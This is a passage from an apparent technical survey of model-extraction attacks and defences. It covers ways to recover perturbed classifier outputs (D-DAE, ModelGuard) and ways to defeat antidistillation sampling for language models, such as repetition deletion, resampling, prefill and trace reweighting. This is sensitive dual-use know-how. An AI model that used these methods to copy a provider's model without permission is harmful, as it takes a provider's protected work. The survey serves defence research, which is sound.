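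A loss function that tolerates wrong labels is a more promising change, since it would address the false targets directly. Suppose the attacker trains on labels alone, and the copy assigns 1% probability to a wrong class that the API returns as its top prediction. Cross-entropy pushes the score for that class up by 0.99. The absolute-error loss, which adds up the differences between the label and the copy's probabilities, pushes it up by only about 0.02. The two losses push equally hard when the copy assigns the class 50%. A copy that has already learned to recognise sparrows would change little in response to an occasional sparrow labelled "finch".

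This depends on the copy learning the right class before it is trained on too many false labels. Training with the absolute-error loss is also slow at the start, when the copy gives every class a low probability and even correct labels change it little. And if GRAD² boosts the same wrong class for most pictures of sparrows, the labels contain little evidence that the class is wrong. Neither the MAD paper nor the GRAD² paper tests a noise-robust loss.

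Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, tested an attacker who changed the loss by adding a second task, recognising how far a picture had been rotated, in the hope that the copy would learn better visual features. Against MAD, this lowered the copy's accuracy from 83.6% to 80.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.9% to 43.5% on the birds. It also lowered accuracy when there was no defence, so the extra task was probably a poor choice, and the result has little bearing on noise-robust losses.

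Research on model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training images from a model, offers a precedent for testing optimisers. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) re-examines defences with a different attack loss and ten times the usual learning rate. It raises the rate because a defence may obstruct an attack only at the attack's default step size. An attacker facing GRAD² could similarly try several learning rates for each optimiser and keep the best copy.

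### Label-only training against GRAD²

Mazeika and colleagues did test label-only training as a countermeasure to GRAD², using the attacker with unrelated pictures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Discarding the probabilities raised the copy's error in most settings, but the copy lost less accuracy as the perturbations grew stronger. The researchers conclude that GRAD² remains a strong defence.

At a small budget, GRAD² changes few top classes, so an attacker who keeps only the labels removes most of the perturbation. But losing the probabilities hurts the attacker more than the perturbation would. At a large budget, the probabilities are so distorted that the attacker does better with only the labels.

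An attacker can use the same answers to train one copy on the probabilities and another on the labels, with no extra queries, and then pick the better copy using a small set of correctly labelled pictures. The defence should therefore be judged by the lower of the two copies' errors at each query budget. By that measure, GRAD² is as strong as claimed at small budgets but weaker at large ones, where the copy trained on labels has the lower error.

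The label-only test also leaves out the attacker with related pictures, whom Mazeika and colleagues consider more important to defend against. The victim is probably more confident about such pictures, so GRAD² would change fewer of their labels. Attacks that estimate the clean probabilities are another gap. Tang and colleagues ran such attacks against MAD and several other defences, as did *QUEEN* (2024), which proposes a later defence, but neither included GRAD².

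## Estimating the clean answers: D-DAE and ModelGuard

A recovery attack estimates the clean answers and trains the copy on the estimates. By contrast, an attacker who only changes the optimiser still trains on altered answers, and one who keeps only the labels loses any other information in the probabilities. If the estimates are good, the transfer set is nearly as useful as one from an undefended API. In 2018, Lee and colleagues' small recovery network did worse than label-only training against reverse sigmoid, but later recovery attacks were more successful.

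### How D-DAE learns to undo a defence

Many defences apply a fixed function p, so the same clean posterior always gives the same altered one, ỹ = p(y). An attacker who can run p can apply it to the posteriors of their own models and produce any number of pairs (ỹ, y) without querying the victim. Undoing the defence is then a supervised learning problem with ỹ as the input and y as the target.

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *D-DAE*, built an attack on this idea that also works out which defence it is facing. Combining the summary in *QUEEN* with the details that Tang and colleagues give of their own implementation, the attack goes as follows:

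1. The attacker trains several small classifiers, called shadow models, on public data. Their posteriors serve as examples of clean answers.
2. The attacker applies each defence the provider might be using to these posteriors.
3. A meta-classifier learns to tell from the answers which defence produced them, and the attacker runs it on the victim's answers.
4. A second network, the restorer, learns to turn the altered answers of that defence back into clean ones.
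5. The attacker passes the victim's answers through the restorer and trains the copy on the results.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's parameters or training data, but must be able to imitate the defence. Some defences have a secret component, such as the random weights of MAD's surrogate, which affect its answers. But MAD's changes follow the same pattern whatever the surrogate, so a restorer trained with a different surrogate can probably still learn to undo the changes. The attack also depends heavily on the shadow models' posteriors resembling the victim's.

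*Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes a framework with the same two parts, detection and recovery. In tests on five datasets and four defences, the framework improved the accuracy of copies by up to 82.42%, though this maximum doesn't show the typical gain. The paper also reports promising results against unknown defences on commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++.

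### Choosing between two possible clean answers

Sometimes a defence changes two clean posteriors into the same altered answer, and no restorer can identify the right one from that answer alone. The attacker then has to consider how common each posterior is.

Take the answer that MAD returned for the bird picture earlier, (0.49, 0.14, 0.37) for sparrow, wren and finch, with a budget of 0.54. MAD could have boosted finch or sparrow but not wren, so reversing the formula gives two candidates:

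- A, if MAD boosted finch: (0.700, 0.200, 0.100)
- B, if MAD boosted sparrow: (0.220, 0.214, 0.566)

Suppose the attacker simulates 1,000 answers with shadow models. Of the clean posteriors, 30 are close to A and 10 are close to B. These counts give the attacker's prior. The simulated defence turns 20 of the 30 and 5 of the 10 into something like the observed answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A given the observed answer is 20/(20 + 5) = 80%.

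The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

0.8 × A + 0.2 × B = (0.604, 0.203, 0.193)

Its expected squared error is 0.072, compared with 0.090 for always choosing A and 0.120 for using the altered answer as it is. If the prior made B more common, the same altered answer would lead to a different estimate. A restorer trained on squared error learns this kind of average from its examples, so its estimates also depend on the prior in those examples.

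If the attacker knew that the defence never changed the top class, they could rule out B, because B's top class is finch and the returned answer ranks sparrow first. A guarantee that the top class stays the same protects honest users, but it can also make the clean answer easier to recover.

### ModelGuard's threat model and its two variants

Tang and colleagues designed ModelGuard for an attacker who knows the defence well enough to reproduce it. The attacker also knows the victim's architecture, has images from a similar domain and can send any number of queries, including repeats. The researchers exclude randomised defences from their analysis because the attacker could average repeated answers to get a fixed mapping.

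The provider tries to make the attacker's recovered answers as wrong as possible under three constraints. The L1 distance between the clean and altered answers must not exceed ε, the top class must stay the same, and the result must be a valid list of probabilities. But the provider doesn't know how the attacker will recover the answers, and the two variants of ModelGuard make opposite assumptions about this.

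ModelGuard-W assumes a weak attacker who trains on the answers more or less as they come. It chooses ỹ to minimise

Σₖ ỹₖ log yₖ

which moves probability to the classes the victim considers least likely. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve exactly. For the clean bird answer (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a budget of 0.54, the provider moves 0.27 from sparrow to finch and returns (0.43, 0.20, 0.37).

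An attacker who knows the rule can undo this change. The rule moved 0.27 from the top class to another class. Wren has only 0.20, so the other class must be finch, and moving 0.27 from finch back to sparrow restores the clean answer exactly.

ModelGuard-S assumes the best possible recovery and tries to leave the attacker without enough information. It gives many different clean answers the same altered answer, a technique known as quantisation. The API keeps an ordered list of stored answers for each top class and handles a query in three steps:

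1. It computes the clean answer and looks through the list for its top class.
2. If no stored answer lies within ε of the clean one, it adds the clean answer to the end of the list.
3. It returns the first stored answer within ε.

Suppose the sparrow list is empty and the first picture's clean answer is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The API stores this answer and returns it unchanged. A second picture has the clean answer (0.60, 0.15, 0.25), which is 0.30 away from the stored one, and a third has (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), which is 0.50 away. With a budget of 0.54, the API returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for both, so the attacker can't tell the three clean answers apart.

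The order of the list keeps answers consistent. If the API returned the nearest stored answer instead of the first suitable one, a newly stored answer could change the response to an old picture, revealing that the picture lies near a border between two stored answers. Tang and colleagues tested a version that used the nearest answer by sending it 50,000 pictures twice. On Caltech256, 2,335 answers changed, and averaging the two responses for those pictures reduced the mean distance from the clean answer from 0.300 to 0.193. Too few answers changed to affect the copy's accuracy much, and the ordered version avoids the leak.

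### The attacks in Tang and colleagues' comparison

Tang and colleagues ran D-DAE without its meta-classifier, since their attacker already knows the defence. They trained a three-layer restorer on a million pairs from twenty shadow models. They also built their own attack from the Bayesian calculation. The ideal version lists every possible clean answer with its altered form, finds the entries whose altered form matches what the API returned, and averages their clean answers.

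A complete table would be too large to build, so the researchers used a partial one, again with a million entries. They took the victim's true clean answer to each of the attacker's 50,000 queries and drew 20 random variations around it. They call the lookup in this table the partial Bayes attack. D-DAE+ is a version of D-DAE that trains its restorer on the same table.

The table shows the copy's accuracy on the bird dataset CUB200. The main experiments used Knockoff Nets with 50,000 natural photographs. Copies trained on synthetic pictures were less accurate, reaching only 28.5% on CUB200 when there was no defence. The version of MAD in this comparison leaves the top class unchanged, unlike the original.

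| Defence | Answers as returned | Labels only | D-DAE | D-DAE+ | Partial Bayes | Defended model | Largest L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.1% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 82.2% | 0 |
| Reverse sigmoid | 57.7% | 49.1% | 61.4% | 68.9% | 71.4% | 82.2% | 1.04 |
| MAD | 49.9% | 49.1% | 60.9% | 69.2% | 71.2% | 82.2% | 1.00 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 52.1% | 27.3% | 39.1% | 53.4% | 71.6% | 81.2% | 1.88 |
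| Rounding to one decimal | 63.3% | 49.1% | 46.1% | 63.9% | 66.3% | 82.2% | 1.00 |
| Top label only | 49.1% | 49.1% | 48.9% | 29.0% | 33.8% | 82.2% | 1.99 |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.1% | 49.1% | 23.1% | 59.0% | 67.7% | 82.2% | 1.00 |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0% | 49.1% | 45.5% | 53.1% | 55.6% | 82.2% | 1.00 |

D-DAE worked well against MAD and reverse sigmoid. Against MAD, it raised the copy's accuracy by 11 points, which label-only training could not do on this task. On Caltech256, it raised the copy's accuracy from 66.2% to 80.2%, close to the 83.0% reached by a copy of an undefended model. The reverse sigmoid in these tests was mild, because the researchers limited its largest change to about the same budget as the other defences.

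D-DAE made the bird copy worse against Adaptive Misinformation, rounding and both versions of ModelGuard. The shadow models are a likely cause. They were small and learned from a sample of the attacker's public pictures with their original labels, so their posteriors may have been quite different from those of a bird classifier given unfamiliar objects. D-DAE+, which differs only in where its examples come from, did much better against these defences.

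### How realistic the strongest attack is

The partial Bayes attack restored the bird copy to its undefended accuracy against reverse sigmoid, MAD and Adaptive Misinformation. But the attack builds its table from the victim's clean answers, which a real attacker is trying to find. Tang and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't know which entry belongs to which picture, and that they spread the variations widely enough to imitate an attacker without the clean answers.

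The spread is small on tasks with many classes. The variations follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random lists of probabilities, with a precision of eight times the number of classes. For a class with a true probability of 0.7, the standard deviation is about 0.05 with ten classes but only 0.01 with 200. So if the attacker finds the right group of entries for a bird picture, the average of those entries is almost the clean answer.

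The result against Adaptive Misinformation suggests that the table gave the attacker information that the API had withheld. For an unfamiliar picture, that defence returns the misinformation model's answer, and the attacker can't recover the victim's answer from it by reversing a formula. The table could still reveal the victim's answer if it linked each picture's false answer to variations on its true one, which is probably what happened.

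It is safer to treat the partial Bayes results as what an attacker with a near-perfect prior could achieve. The D-DAE results come closer to what an outsider can do now. Even the D-DAE results show that MAD and reverse sigmoid protect a model much less than tests with unadapted attackers suggest.

### Comparing the defences by their worst results

Tang and colleagues rank the defences by the accuracy of the best copy that any of their attacks produced. The victim models' accuracies on the four tasks were 85.7%, 82.2%, 75.1% and 93.7%.

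| Defence | Caltech256 | CUB200 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 71.3% | 66.0% | 87.9% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 82.8% | 71.4% | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| MAD | 82.8% | 71.2% | 65.3% | 87.2% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 82.8% | 71.6% | 65.6% | 87.1% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 81.8% | 66.3% | 64.8% | 87.4% |
| ModelGuard-W | 80.8% | 67.7% | 62.5% | 85.6% |
| ModelGuard-S | 75.2% | 55.6% | 59.7% | 85.4% |
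| Top label only | 75.8% | 53.3% | 61.2% | 86.2% |

ModelGuard-S can't protect a model better than a label-only API does, because it never changes the top class and so reveals the same labels. Yet it appears to do better on three of the four models.

The best attack on the label-only API was smoothing, which used three cropped or mirrored versions of each picture. Tang and colleagues tried smoothing on ModelGuard-S with the full altered probabilities. If the attack had used only the labels, it would have produced the same copies as it did against the label-only API. Those copies reached 75.8% on Caltech256, 61.2% on CIFAR-100 and 86.2% on CIFAR-10, so the worst results for ModelGuard-S are at least that high.

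The choice between the two variants depends on how good the attacker's prior is. Excluding the two attacks that use the table, label-only training is the best reported attack on ModelGuard-W for all four tasks. With label smoothing added, the best copies would be equally accurate against both variants. The advantage of ModelGuard-S is that it resists an attacker with a much better prior than D-DAE had.

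ModelGuard-S gives honest users more useful answers than a label-only API does. Tang and colleagues tested whether a user could still recognise unfamiliar pictures by their low top probability. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a familiar picture gets a higher top probability than an unfamiliar one. The AUROC stayed at 0.8 or above for budgets up to 0.75, and in most cases at 0.7 or above for budgets up to 1.5. A label-only API scores 0.5, no better than guessing. ModelGuard-S also needs little extra computation, whereas ModelGuard-W and MAD slow the API down noticeably.

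On CIFAR-10, where labels alone were enough for a copy with 83.5% accuracy, all the defences made little difference.

### What the information-theoretic argument guarantees

ModelGuard-S is based on a lower limit on the attacker's error. For a single clean probability y, every recovery function r satisfies

E[(r(ỹ) − y)²] ≥ e^(2h)/(2πe)

Here h is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain y remains once the attacker has seen the altered answer. If y is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width 0.2, then h = ln 0.2 and the limit is 0.2²/17.1, or about 0.0023. The attacker's best guess is the middle of the range, with an expected squared error of 0.0033. More computing power or knowledge of the defence could not reduce this error. Tang and colleagues prove a version of the limit for a batch of answers and derive a similar one for the cross-entropy loss.

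The theorem concerns the error in the probabilities and does not limit the copy's accuracy, which also depends on the labels and the copy's pretraining. An attacker can have a large error in every posterior and still train a good CIFAR-10 copy.

The theorem also doesn't give a value for h. Minimising the information in the answers under a distance limit is a classical problem in data compression, and ModelGuard-S approximates the solution one query at a time. Tang and colleagues used the number of stored answers as a rough guide to the uncertainty. As this number grew, the partial Bayes attack recovered the answers more precisely and the copies became more accurate.

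The batch version is also fragile when an API returns some clean answers. When ModelGuard-S stores a new answer, it returns that answer unaltered. An attacker who is the API's only user can recognise these unaltered answers because they have never appeared before. Once the attacker knows one clean answer exactly, the entropy of the whole batch is minus infinity and the limit falls to zero, so the published formula gives no useful minimum error for the batch as a whole. The other answers aren't necessarily exposed, and at ε = 1.5 the API stored few new answers after the first 4,000 queries.

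As with rounding, an attacker could also learn more by sending further queries that change a picture gradually until the API switches to a different stored answer. This narrows down the clean answer at that point. The threat model allows unlimited queries, but none of the reported attacks on ModelGuard-S uses this method.

### The noise transition matrix

Wu, Fu and colleagues, in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix* (2024), proposed a defence that simply multiplies the posterior by a fixed matrix T. They call it EMMA. Each row of T belongs to one class and states how the API spreads that class's probability over all the classes. If the rows for sparrow, wren and finch are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), the bird answer becomes

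0.7 × (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) + 0.2 × (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) + 0.1 × (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) = (0.49, 0.19, 0.32)

The provider chooses T in advance using a surrogate. In each round, the provider trains the surrogate for a trial step on the altered answers. It then adjusts T so that this step lowers the surrogate's confidence in the victim's top class, while the returned answer still gives that class a high probability. A weight λ balances the two aims. The provider then trains the surrogate for a real step with the new T. Once T is finished, defending a query takes only one matrix multiplication.

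Against an attacker who trained on the answers as returned, the defence did better than MAD and GRAD². When it lowered the defended bird classifier's accuracy by one point, it reduced the accuracy of a copy trained on related pictures from 62.1% to 36.4%, compared with 51.0% under MAD and 50.3% under GRAD². With unrelated pictures, the copy's accuracy fell from 48.9% to 19.1%. On CIFAR-10 with related pictures, the reduction was smaller, from 91.8% to 84.1%.

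The main experiments use Knockoff Nets without adapting it to the defence. Wu and colleagues varied the number of queries and also tested a matrix optimised for related pictures against an attacker with unrelated ones, and the matrix remained effective. These are useful checks on whether the provider has to know the attacker's data, but the attacker doesn't try to estimate T in either.

If the victim is almost certain that a picture shows a sparrow, the API returns roughly the sparrow row of T. One clear picture per class should therefore be enough to estimate the whole matrix, which means ten pictures for CIFAR-10 and 200 for the birds. If T is invertible, as it is in the example, the attacker can then compute y = ỹT⁻¹, but this may amplify small errors. For one CIFAR-10 matrix, Wu and colleagues report a noise rate of 77%, meaning that an average row moves 77% of its class's probability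 to other classes. If the matrix spread this evenly over the other nine classes, inverting it would multiply any error in the answer by about seven.

The attacker can avoid the inversion by multiplying the copy's output by T during training and comparing the result with the altered answer. To match that answer, the copy has to learn the clean posterior. Wu and colleagues themselves describe this method, called loss correction, as a standard use of transition matrices in training on noisy labels. Training on labels alone is another obvious response, because the largest entry in each row of T belongs to the correct class, so a confident answer keeps its label.

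*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) cites D-DAE as a reason to avoid fixed perturbations like these, and uses a hidden model to compute a new perturbation for each query. When the target is a language model, the attacker can use rewriting as the recovery step. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) includes attackers who paraphrase each protected answer, or translate it from English to French and back, before training the copy. These attackers need no examples of clean answers, but rewriting can also remove information that the copy would have learned from.

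## Antidistillation sampling and repeated sampling from a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, sampling each from its probabilities for the next token. Recovery attacks on classifiers work back from altered probabilities to clean ones, but an attacker who sees only the text can't do this. Because sampling is random, though, the attacker can send the same prompt again, get a different answer and keep the better one. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed a defence (ADS) that shifts the victim's probabilities while the model is writing. Three later papers attacked ADS in different ways.

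### How ADS tilts the probabilities

Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer, and this trace makes their outputs so useful for training a copy. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) is designed to make the trace harmful to train on while keeping the final answer usually correct.

The provider needs a surrogate and a set of reference problems on which to measure the surrogate's loss. Let g be the gradient of that loss, which the provider computes once in advance. Training the surrogate on a single token would move its parameters in the direction that makes the token more probable. To a first approximation, the loss would then change in proportion to

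Δ(token) = g · ∇ log p(token)

A positive Δ means training on the token would make the surrogate worse at the reference problems. Δ is the same quantity as a class's value in GRAD², with g as the target direction.

Computing Δ directly would take a separate gradient for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. ADS instead keeps a second copy of the surrogate, with its parameters θ shifted a small distance h along g, and compares the two:

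Δ̂(token) = [log p(token; θ + hg) − log p(token; θ)] / h

The shift makes the surrogate slightly worse at the reference problems, so Δ̂ is high for tokens that the damaged version prefers. Running both versions once gives Δ̂ for the whole vocabulary. The victim then draws its next token with probability proportional to

p(token)^(1/τ) × e^(λΔ̂(token))

Here p is the victim's own probability and τ is the temperature, with higher temperatures making sampling more random. The setting λ controls the strength of the defence, and λ = 0 gives ordinary sampling.

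Suppose the victim model has written "2 times 30 minutes equals" and assigns a probability of 90% to "60", 8% to "30" and 2% to "Palest", a fragment from a real ADS trace. Let λΔ̂ be 0, 1 and 3 for these three tokens, with τ = 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(λΔ̂) and rescaling gives 59%, 14% and 26%. Doubling λ raises the probability of "Palest" to 84%. Because the tilt is exponential, a small increase in λ can turn text with an occasional odd word into nonsense.

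### The reported trade-off

Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the victim, Qwen2.5-3B as the surrogate and Llama-3.2-3B as the copy. The surrogate and the copy came from different model families, so the defence had to transfer to a network it wasn't computed on. They tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

They compared ADS with raising the temperature, which also makes the victim's answers worse to learn from. With ADS, a victim that was still 70% accurate could produce traces that left the copy less accurate than before it trained on them. With temperature alone, the victim's accuracy had to fall to 20% for the same effect. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that, on GSM8K, ADS reduces the copy's accuracy by about 40% for a 20% drop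 in the victim's.

The victim's accuracy here depends only on its final answers, so it doesn't measure all of the harm to honest users. In one published example, from a victim with about 71% accuracy, the trace begins with the word "fiber" repeated many times and a statement that the model only handles XML-RPC requests, followed by a correct solution. A user who wants to check the working would probably consider that answer spoiled.

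Savani and colleagues call their paper a proof of concept. Their attacker sent each prompt once and trained on the responses, without trying to counter the defence.

### A threat model in three parts

Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich re-tested antidistillation sampling (ADS) in June 2026 to show how much the assessment of a defence depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. They describe an attacker by the query budget Q, the data budget D and the interface.

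Only API calls and distinct prompts count toward the attacker's budgets. Work on the attacker's own computers, including cleaning the answers and training the copy, doesn't count because the provider can't limit it. Calls and prompts have separate budgets because good prompts are hard to produce in large numbers, while reusing a prompt requires only another API fee. As with noisy classifiers, repeated queries are worthwhile because new inputs are hard to get.

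The interface covers what the attacker can send, what the provider does to the text after the defence has acted, and what the attacker receives. Some APIs let users set the temperature, and some return token probabilities. Some also allow prefill, where the user writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues it. DeepSeek's API offers prefill, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Several providers return a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the trace itself.

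According to Libon and colleagues, almost all earlier evaluations of defences for language models assumed the same weak attacker, who calls the model once per prompt, receives only text and does no cleaning. For this attacker, Q = D only because both equal the size of the benchmark.

### Cleaning the answers

For the re-test, the researchers kept the original three models and training settings. They gave the attacker 5,231 prompts, 70% of the GSM8K training set, and focused on five values of λ from 0.0553 to 0.107, at which the victim kept an accuracy of at least 70%.

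Antidistillation sampling (ADS) traces often get stuck in repetition. Once the victim model has repeated a nonsense token a few times, another repeat becomes the most likely continuation, and this may continue until the trace reaches the length limit. The simplest attack cuts the repetition by shortening long runs of the same character, removing consecutive identical lines and reducing repeated sequences of up to six tokens to a single occurrence.

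Deleting repetitions recovered much of the lost accuracy without any extra calls or any knowledge of how ADS works. In the original evaluation, training on the traces at the stronger settings left the copy less accurate than it was at the start. With the repetitions deleted, training on the traces improved the copy at all five values of λ. The attacker was otherwise the same as in the original test, so ADS had looked stronger than it was even under its own assumptions.

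Other kinds of cleaning gave mixed results:

- GPT-4o mini marked noisy tokens for deletion and could add nothing of its own. Together with repetition deletion, this reduced the effect of ADS to roughly one point of the copy's accuracy for every point of the victim's.
- The copy itself rewrote the traces after seeing two examples of cleaned ones, which worked about as well at these values of λ.
- Discarding traces with a wrong final answer brought only a marginal gain.
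- Removing tokens that the copy found improbable made the result worse than repetition deletion alone, perhaps because a surprising number or step is sometimes the one the copy needs to learn.

### Asking again

The attacker can also retry prompts that the victim got wrong. Libon and colleagues first tested this without raising the query budget, so each retry meant leaving out another prompt. Allowing one, two or three retries per prompt produced a copy that performed about as well as one made with no retries.

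This is unsurprising. Suppose every call has an 80% chance of returning a correct answer. Sending all 5,231 prompts once yields about 4,185 correct answers. With one retry for each wrong answer, a prompt uses 1.2 calls on average, so the same 5,231 calls cover only about 4,359 prompts. Of these, 96% end up correct, which is again about 4,185. Retrying removes most of the wrong answers from the transfer set, but discarding wrong answers had helped little.

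Repeated sampling becomes useful when the attacker can make more queries than there are prompts. The researchers raised the query budget to 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 times the number of prompts, allowing up to two retries per prompt at a time and using repetition deletion throughout. The copied model improved steadily as the budget grew. At the three smallest values of λ, from 0.0553 to 0.0711, a budget of at least twice the number of prompts nearly restored the accuracy it reached with answers sampled without ADS.

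Repeated sampling works differently from averaging a classifier's noisy scores. ADS always pushes the probabilities towards harmful tokens, so averaging many answers would recover the tilted distribution rather than the clean one. The attacker benefits because the damage varies between draws. In some draws, the harmful tokens don't appear at the points that matter, and those draws tend to end in a correct answer.

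Libon and colleagues also ran a comparison that the tests of prediction poisoning lacked. They applied the same resampling to a victim without ADS that made mistakes only because of a high temperature. The copy hardly changed, so the gain under ADS isn't a general benefit of training on more correct answers. Resampling also has limits, since the size of the budget made almost no difference at the highest λ in their wider tests, where the victim's own accuracy is very low.

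The attack needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. GSM8K comes with reference answers, and an attacker who wants code can run it against tests. Essays and legal advice have no such check. The attacker might take the majority among several final answers or use another model to judge them, but the re-test doesn't cover either method, and both would sometimes keep a bad trace.

### The matched-utility budget

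Libon and colleagues derive the attacker's query budget from the defence's effect on honest users, since a provider could object that four calls per prompt is unrealistic. When ADS makes the victim model wrong more often, a user who needs a correct answer has to try again, and an attacker can reasonably make as many calls as that user would. The matched-utility budget is the number of prompts multiplied by the average number of tries an honest user needs to get a correct answer.

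If honest users need 1.5 tries per correct answer, the attacker gets an average of 1.5 calls per prompt, or about 7,850 calls for 5,231 prompts. The attacker may distribute these calls unevenly, with one for an easy problem and several for a hard one.

The average number of tries has to be calculated from the individual prompts, not from the victim's overall accuracy. Suppose the victim always solves half of the problems on the first try and solves each of the others half the time. The harder problems need two tries on average, so the overall mean is 1.5. Dividing 1 by the victim's overall accuracy of 0.75 would give only 1.33. Problems that the victim hardly ever solves can raise the mean a lot. Libon and colleagues counted only prompts that the victim solved within 16 tries, which was over 90% of them at the five main values of λ, so their budgets are somewhat low.

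With this budget, the copy recovered almost completely at the higher values of λ in the main range, where ADS hurts users the most. The researchers estimated these results by interpolating between the budgets they tested. Raising λ also increases the number of calls the attacker may make. At λ = 0.182, where the victim solved only 67% of the problems within 16 tries, the matched budget was already above four calls per prompt.

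The rule assumes that honest users notice wrong answers and retry, as a programmer will when code fails its tests. A pupil who trusts the model's arithmetic may instead accept a wrong answer. For such users, the matched budget overstates the number of calls and understates the harm.

### Supplying the first token

Libon and colleagues then let the attacker prefill every reply with the single token "First". This raised the copy's accuracy by about five points at every query budget. At the larger budgets, the copy came close to full recovery for all five values of λ.

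ADS has the most influence where the victim's probability is spread over several tokens. In the earlier example, "60" was 45 times as probable as "Palest", so for "Palest" to become the more likely choice, its λΔ̂ has to exceed that of "60" by ln 45, or about 3.8. If the two leading tokens had probabilities of 40% and 20%, a difference of 0.7 would be enough. A solution can open in many ways, so the probability is spread out at the start of a trace, and ADS often inserts an irrelevant word there. Once "First" is in place, the probability is more concentrated for the tokens that follow. The researchers found that ADS changed the most probable token less often after the prefill.

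A provider can prevent this by not offering prefill. An attacker could still ask in the prompt for a reply that begins with "First", but the victim model would have to generate that word using ADS.

### Weighting the answers: The Distillation Game

A month before the re-test, *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, May 2026) described an attacker who makes no extra calls and leaves the traces unchanged, but trains more on the useful traces and less on the harmful ones.

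They treat defence and attack as a game in which the provider moves first. The provider may change the victim's distribution over answers, and the attacker may reweight the answers it receives. Each has its own limit on the size of the change, set in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If v is the value of an answer for training, the attacker's best response is to weight each answer in proportion to e^(ηv), where η grows with the attacker's limit. The provider's best response is to multiply each answer's probability by e^(−λv).

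The attacker estimates v by computing the gradient of the copy's loss on held-out problems and checking how much a training step on the answer would reduce that loss. This is the ADS penalty with its sign reversed, summed over the answer and computed on the actual copy, whereas the defence has to approximate the copy with a surrogate. Because the attacker has the copy, it can also update the scores throughout training. With η = 0.5, as in the experiments, three traces with values of 2, 0 and −2 would get 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight.

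The same framework led Allouah and colleagues to a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts (PoE). It treats an answer as valuable if the victim finds it much more probable than a weaker surrogate does. The provider draws each token with probability proportional to

p_victim^(1−γ) × p_surrogate^γ

Suppose the victim gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the surrogate gives them 30% and 70%. With γ = 0.65, PoE changes the victim's probabilities to 48% and 52%. This makes the victim write more like the weaker surrogate, which leaves the copy less to learn. PoE needs only one run of the surrogate per token and no gradients.

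The experiments used the same three models as the original ADS paper. The table compares training on all answers weighted equally with training on the reweighted answers.

| Task | Defence | Victim accuracy | Copy, equal weights | Copy, reweighted | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
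| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH | ADS | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | PoE | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, the unadapted attacker lost 23 points under ADS, but the adaptive attacker lost only about five, roughly as many as the victim. Reweighting gave no advantage without a defence, so the gain comes from avoiding the harmful traces, not from the held-out problems themselves. The MATH results support the same conclusion but are less certain. The 9% figure for PoE averages three runs and has a standard error of almost three points. The gap between ADS and PoE against the adaptive attacker is also too small to rank them.

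PoE's clearer advantages are its speed and its more readable traces. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how easily a reader could check each step. PoE produced more high-scoring traces than ADS on both tasks. A human who rated 30 of the traces without knowing their origin mostly agreed with Claude's ratings.

Simple filtering helped much less than reweighting. When the researchers discarded every trace that contained an unexpected script or a token repeated more than eight times in a row, the copy gained 2.6 points under ADS and 5.5 under PoE. Reweighting the unfiltered traces did better by 15.7 and 12.7 points. Deleting repetition had worked well for Libon and colleagues, probably because they removed only the repeated passages and kept the rest of the trace, whereas the filter also discarded the good reasoning.

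ADS is also sensitive to its choice of surrogate. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the three-billion-parameter surrogate with a surrogate half that size and left λ unchanged, the victim's accuracy fell to 21%. A much lower λ brought it back to 82%, and at that setting reweighting raised the copy's accuracy from 40% to 52%. PoE kept the victim's accuracy at 78% with its old setting.

They also looked at a defence by Ma and colleagues that rewrites traces after the victim has finished. It reportedly cut the copy's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6% and made the victim slightly more accurate. But in the published training data, the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two. Such a defence withholds the reasoning instead of altering it, so honest users lose it too.

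The reweighting attacker sends no new queries and does not clean the answers it has collected, so Allouah and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on how much an attacker can extract despite the defences. An attacker could resample wrong answers, delete the repetitions and then reweight what remains, but neither research group tested that combination.

### Training on after the copy is made

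An attacker who has collected the victim's answers will probably go on improving the copy by other means. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested ADS against an attacker who then uses reinforcement learning, in which the copy writes many solutions to each problem and training makes the correct ones more likely. This requires problems with checkable answers but no further calls to the victim.

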